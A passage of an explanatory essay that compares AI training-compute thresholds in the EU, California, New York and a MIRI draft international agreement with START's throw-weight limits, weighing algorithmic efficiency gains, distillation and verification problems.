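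California and New York now both use compute to classify models and revenue to classify companies. New York's bill originally used compute for both. The amendments define a "large frontier developer" as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as California does, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. These companies have the heaviest duties, including publishing and following a safety framework, according to Davis Polk. The amendments also cut New York's maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

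### What the European Commission counts

START's negotiators had to decide which parts of a missile counted as payload, and regulators setting a compute threshold must similarly decide which operations count as training. As a general rule, the Commission says providers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the main training run (pre-training), fine-tuning, and generating synthetic training data that is not public. If a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. If it builds a model by merging existing ones, it must include the compute used to train them.

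The Commission does not count compute used for safety tests and other evaluations, failed experiments, or research that helps only by teaching the company's staff something. It also does not count the training of the "parent" model in distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A small model that learned from a very large one can therefore have a low official total, although the compute used to generate any private data for it with the large model would count.

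Providers must make their first estimate before the main training run starts. They may use the formula or the hardware method, and the Commission accepts a 30 percent margin of error. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be acceptable for a model whose true figure is slightly above 10^25. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking its compute in case the total later crosses it.

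If the original provider trains a model further, even after release, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the original total. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

In the 6 × 10^24 FLOP example, a third is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train the model on about 3.3 trillion more tokens. The Commission chose a fraction because the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were that large, and wrote the rule mainly for future ones.

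### From a trigger to a cap

All of these laws let a company train a model with as much compute as it likes, provided it carries out the duties that apply above the threshold. START, by contrast, set a throw-weight limit that neither side was allowed to exceed.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft agreement that would cap training compute. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely, which the researchers think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country.

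| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft agreement | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 | Draft agreement | Ban on further training of an existing model |
| 10^23 | EU guidelines | A model that generates language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose |
| 10^24 | Draft agreement | Ban on training |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk |
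| 10^26 | California; New York from January 2027 | Transparency and safety duties |

The example model, at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, would escape the EU's systemic-risk presumption and both American laws. The draft agreement would ban it.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

Scher and colleagues set the ban slightly below the level of strong models from 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They wanted a low limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and they expected better methods to make models of a given size more capable.

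For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its training code, data and compute estimate before starting. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods from an approved list. A new international technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

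The 10^23 FLOP limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments could not stop people from using downloaded copies, but Scher and colleagues think governments could prevent large modifications to them.

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are to enforce these limits. Each country would therefore have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared and monitored facility. Large data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A developer using undeclared chips could therefore reach the monitored range, but reaching the banned level would be impractical.

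Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and could check what the chips were doing by using cameras, measuring power use and rerunning declared work. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips from members. The United States and China could also agree to limit annual chip production, so that no country could stockpile enough chips to break out of the agreement quickly.

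The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers get more capability from the same compute. The restrictions cover research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and improvements in AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

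The technical body's director-general could change the compute limits, the size of a monitored cluster or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agreement's Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system can do, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a system's capabilities before training it. Nitze reasoned similarly in 1974, when he called missile accuracy unverifiable and proposed limits on throw-weight. Scher and colleagues' draft cites START as a precedent, including its requirement that each side share the telemetry from its missile tests.

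### The diplomatic position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no published agreement between governments limits training compute. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there was no political will for the agreement they proposed, and that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt development.

The two governments have since begun to discuss AI risks. After a September 2026 summit, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human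 control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that commitment, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). The commitment concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not limit the size of the models developers train, even if both governments kept it.

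## Whether training compute fails in the way throw-weight did

Training compute may become a worse guide to AI capability as training methods improve, just as throw-weight became a worse guide to the threat from missiles as guidance improved. Nobody seems to have compared the two measures by name, and the researchers cited here write only about AI or about arms control in general.

### Accuracy and algorithmic efficiency

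Between 1974 and 1988, the K value of an SS-18 warhead rose about sixteenfold, mostly because of better accuracy, which throw-weight does not measure. Gains in algorithmic efficiency, the capability a given amount of compute yields, could undermine a compute cap in a similar way. If better methods cut the compute needed for some capability to a tenth, a developer can stay under the cap and train a model that once needed ten times as much compute.

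Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single capability scale, and related capability C to training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability (C) rises with training compute (F), and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family shares one training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which means the compute needed for a given capability can fall by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This result depends heavily on k, and the three families gave factors from 1 to 50 a year.

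Anson Ho reviewed this and other estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. His best guess was a tenfold improvement each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50 times. This included gains from post-training (further training after a model's main run). He indicated that these numbers were rough.

The table applies these rates to the ban at 10^24 FLOP in the draft superintelligence agreement. The last column shows how much compute a developer using the methods available when the cap began would have needed to match a model trained at the cap three years later.

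| Efficiency gain per year | Source | Gain after three years | Equivalent of a 10^24 FLOP cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Anson Ho's range | 8× | 8 × 10^24 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 216× | 2 × 10^26 |
| 10× | Anson Ho's best guess | 1,000× | 10^27 |
| 50× | High end of Anson Ho's range | 125,000× | 10^29 |

If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, then after about six months a developer could match DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, without breaking the ban. If it doubles each year, that would take 19 months. The SS-18's designers took 14 years to raise K sixteenfold. K and algorithmic efficiency measure different things, but at Ho's best guess AI developers would make a sixteenfold gain in efficiency in about 14 months. START took nine years to negotiate, and a compute cap could lose most of its effect in much less time.

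Other estimates are just as far apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the institute behind the draft agreement, covers only how quickly developers learn to reproduce a capability that some model already has. That is the relevant rate for a cap set below the level of existing models.

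A cap on training compute might also slow the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3 times the LSTM's efficiency at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. The paper attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scales. If that is right, much of the measured progress came from using a few ideas with more and more compute, and developers held at 10^24 FLOP would gain efficiency more slowly than the table assumes.

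The evidence for this is thin, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates to 10^23. Ho also thinks that better training data explains much of the progress. He points out that models improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which would be surprising if most of the progress came from scale.

Progress could also speed up if AI systems do more of the research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and fixed compute for running AI. In the model, it keeps accelerating only if AI systems take over research tasks quickly enough and the amount of research done per unit of compute also rises quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress was the largest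 source of uncertainty. The model leaves out shortages of training compute, so we can't tell from it what would happen under a cap, but its results are a reason not to rely on a constant yearly rate of progress.

### Capability that the count misses

SALT I's launcher count did not account for the extra warheads that MIRVs put on each missile. Throw-weight was a better measure, because it limited how many warheads a missile could lift. Training compute is more like the launcher count in this respect, because developers can make a model much more capable in ways that add little to its training compute.

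Pre-training, the main training run, used to take 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also rely on synthetic data, distillation and post-training that teaches a model to reason through problems. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a difference equal to about a year of progress by the leading models. A regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have placed the less capable one higher.

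Distillation can save even more compute. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capability of the teacher model it learned from and needed only 3 percent of the compute. A worldwide cap would limit this method, because nobody could lawfully train a stronger teacher. But people could keep using existing strong models as teachers unless inspectors stopped them.

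A limit on training compute does not count inference compute, which a model uses when it runs. Letting a model work longer on a problem can improve its answers with no further training. For a widely used model, total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. But inference needs chips, so inspectors who monitored every large cluster could still detect it.

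### Which side the measure favours

In 1990 the Soviet Union had 2.8 times as much throw-weight as the United States, and the United States was the side that wanted a limit. The United States now leads in compute, so an equal cap would restrict it more than it would restrict China.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose limits in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They say China favours AI arms control because it is behind in models and hardware and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They also expect American institutions to enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese government ignores it. They would rather the United States acted alone and denied China chips and chipmaking equipment.

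Limits on compute can therefore help either country. A shared cap on training would narrow the American lead, while American export controls are meant to preserve it. The level of a shared cap also affects who has to give something up. START's throw-weight limit fell between the American and Soviet totals, so only the Soviet Union had to cut. American and Chinese developers have already used more than 10^24 FLOP, so a ban at that level would require both countries to give something up.

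America's lead in compute may also overstate its lead in capability, much as throw-weight overstated the Soviet advantage. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, note that Chinese companies trained two strong models, Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with American export controls. If Chinese developers get more capability from each FLOP, an equal cap would favour them further.

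### What inspectors can see

Throw-weight was hard to verify, and the two sides still disagreed about the SS-N-23's throw-weight when they signed START. A large training run is easier to spot, so it is more like the missile silos that satellites counted under SALT I.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems, including START's, had no known major failures. Baker concludes that inspectors could manage the main difficulties of verifying AI training if engineers first developed secure ways to check chips without exposing the data and software on them. Governments would also need to start with a limited system that they could expand, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

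Satellites can find a data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, considers this problem in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay on what arms control can teach about verifying limits on AI. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might need records of chip use, network traffic and the training itself. The same records could reveal a company's methods or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. Each government would then want to restrict access, which would leave more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections.

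Dodge and Hochberg think verification is close to impossible. They call it a category error to apply arms control's method of counting and capping to AI, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no visible change. This is a good argument against trying to verify how people use a model, but it has less bearing on whether inspectors could detect a large training run. They also cite chip smuggling and Chinese access to American cloud services as evidence that controls can be evaded. The export controls they prefer would have the same problem, although they could reply that imperfect export controls still slow China, while a treaty that only the United States obeys slows the United States.

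Better algorithms would make training harder to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that algorithms become about 3 times more efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters to detect the same capability. Missile silos, by contrast, stayed roughly the same size as missiles became more accurate.

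### Copies, and the lack of a physical limit

START limited the throw-weight of deployed missiles. A country could get under the limit by removing missiles, and could add throw-weight only by building more. Compute limits apply to training a model, but anyone who has the trained model can copy it cheaply, so one secret training run could supply any number of users. According to Daley, a system that detects a banned run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

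Controls on nuclear material are a closer precedent than throw-weight limits in that they also apply to an input. Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium: both have peaceful and harmful uses, need expensive facilities, and come in measurable grades. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips as governments treat enriched uranium. But a developer can copy a trained model without using more training compute, whereas every additional bomb needs more nuclear material.

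Throw-weight also had a physical meaning that training compute lacks. A rocket can lift only so much over a given distance, so START's negotiators could work out how many warheads of a given weight a missile might later carry. Nobody knows the smallest amount of compute that could produce a particular capability. Scher and colleagues based their limits on the observation that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP had so far seemed harmless, and warned that further research could change this. Missile designers could not make the same rocket lift a hundred times as much, but AI researchers may well achieve a gain of that size under a compute cap.

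### How well compute tracks capability

Gupta and Reddie argue that American officials never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, and that compute became the objective because it was easy to count. When the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind a Biden-era framework for chip exports, it cited burdens on industry and diplomacy but did not discuss the risks the framework was supposed to reduce. Gupta and Reddie also describe military models that no compute threshold would catch. Ukrainian forces run models with only millions of parameters on small devices, and a dataset of Chinese origin is used to train models to spot radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers.

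Those examples are strong evidence against relying on compute to slow another country's military use of AI. They matter less for the EU and state laws, which concern general-purpose models. Gupta and Reddie also cite the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, among others, for the broader criticism that training compute should not be equated with the ability to reason. GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 show why that criticism matters for general-purpose models too.

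Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a more limited use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They consider it the most suitable measure currently available for identifying general-purpose models that need further scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, and because regulators can measure it early and have outsiders check it. Their argument requires compute only to be good enough for deciding which models to examine, not to measure danger precisely.

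*Superintelligence Strategy* cites a correlation of more than 95 percent between training compute and benchmark performance. Training compute varies so widely among models that even a correlation this high leaves room for large errors. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, where the best model's training compute had grown almost 5,000-fold. Shared improvements in methods were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. But two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40, and the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold.

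Training compute therefore identifies the strongest models at a given time fairly well, which is mostly what the laws use it for. It is much worse at holding capability to a fixed level over several years, which is what a cap would require. The study's data end before GPT-5, so they may overstate how well compute identifies the strongest models now.

Daley would use training compute as a warning. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China could keep developing AI but would declare large training runs and let each other monitor them. He thinks monitoring training compute is defensible in the near term, because a large run is visible before the model is finished, but says compute is not "a permanent proxy".

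### Changing the limit, adding others, or testing models

Governments could revise their thresholds, but whether to raise or lower them depends on the purpose. A law meant to cover only the most advanced models needs a rising threshold, because more developers can afford large runs every year. Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2028. A cap meant to hold capability steady has to fall as algorithms improve.

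If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, the draft agreement's ban would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP within three years. That is below the level at which the agreement would now start monitoring training. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft would leave undeclared, could do 10^21 FLOP in about a day. Inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters, and compute would lose much of the visibility that made it attractive as a thing to limit. The United States and China could also each veto any permanent reduction.

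Additional limits could reduce the need for such steep cuts. START, for example, capped warheads and heavy missiles as well as throw-weight. The draft agreement's closest equivalent is its separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models, which MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls the "Strict Post-training Threshold".

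The draft's restrictions on algorithm research have no such precedent in SALT or START. Negotiators did not limit missile guidance, and Nitze had called accuracy unverifiable. Algorithm research may be no easier to police, because much of it is ordinary intellectual work and some experiments need few chips. But if the largest gains from that research appear only at large scales, the compute cap would itself prevent some of the algorithmic progress. Whether a cap could last therefore depends a good deal on whether those gains require scale, which nobody has yet tested with experiments at the relevant scale.

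Gupta and Reddie would test capabilities directly. A chemical weapons test, for example, would measure whether a model could design a new toxic molecule, because describing a known nerve agent is much weaker evidence of capability. Government evaluators would run such tests continually, on different combinations of algorithms, data and hardware. If a dangerous task became possible on mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would change its thresholds immediately.

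Tests come closer to measuring what governments worry about, but most of them need a trained model, and by then it may be too late for a cap. Testing also requires more access than counting chips, and a developer could present a model that performs below its real ability. START's negotiators faced a similar problem with missiles flown with light loads, and solved it by calculating what the rocket could lift. Evaluators have no equivalent calculation for a model, so they would have to test it during training and again whenever someone found a better way to use it.
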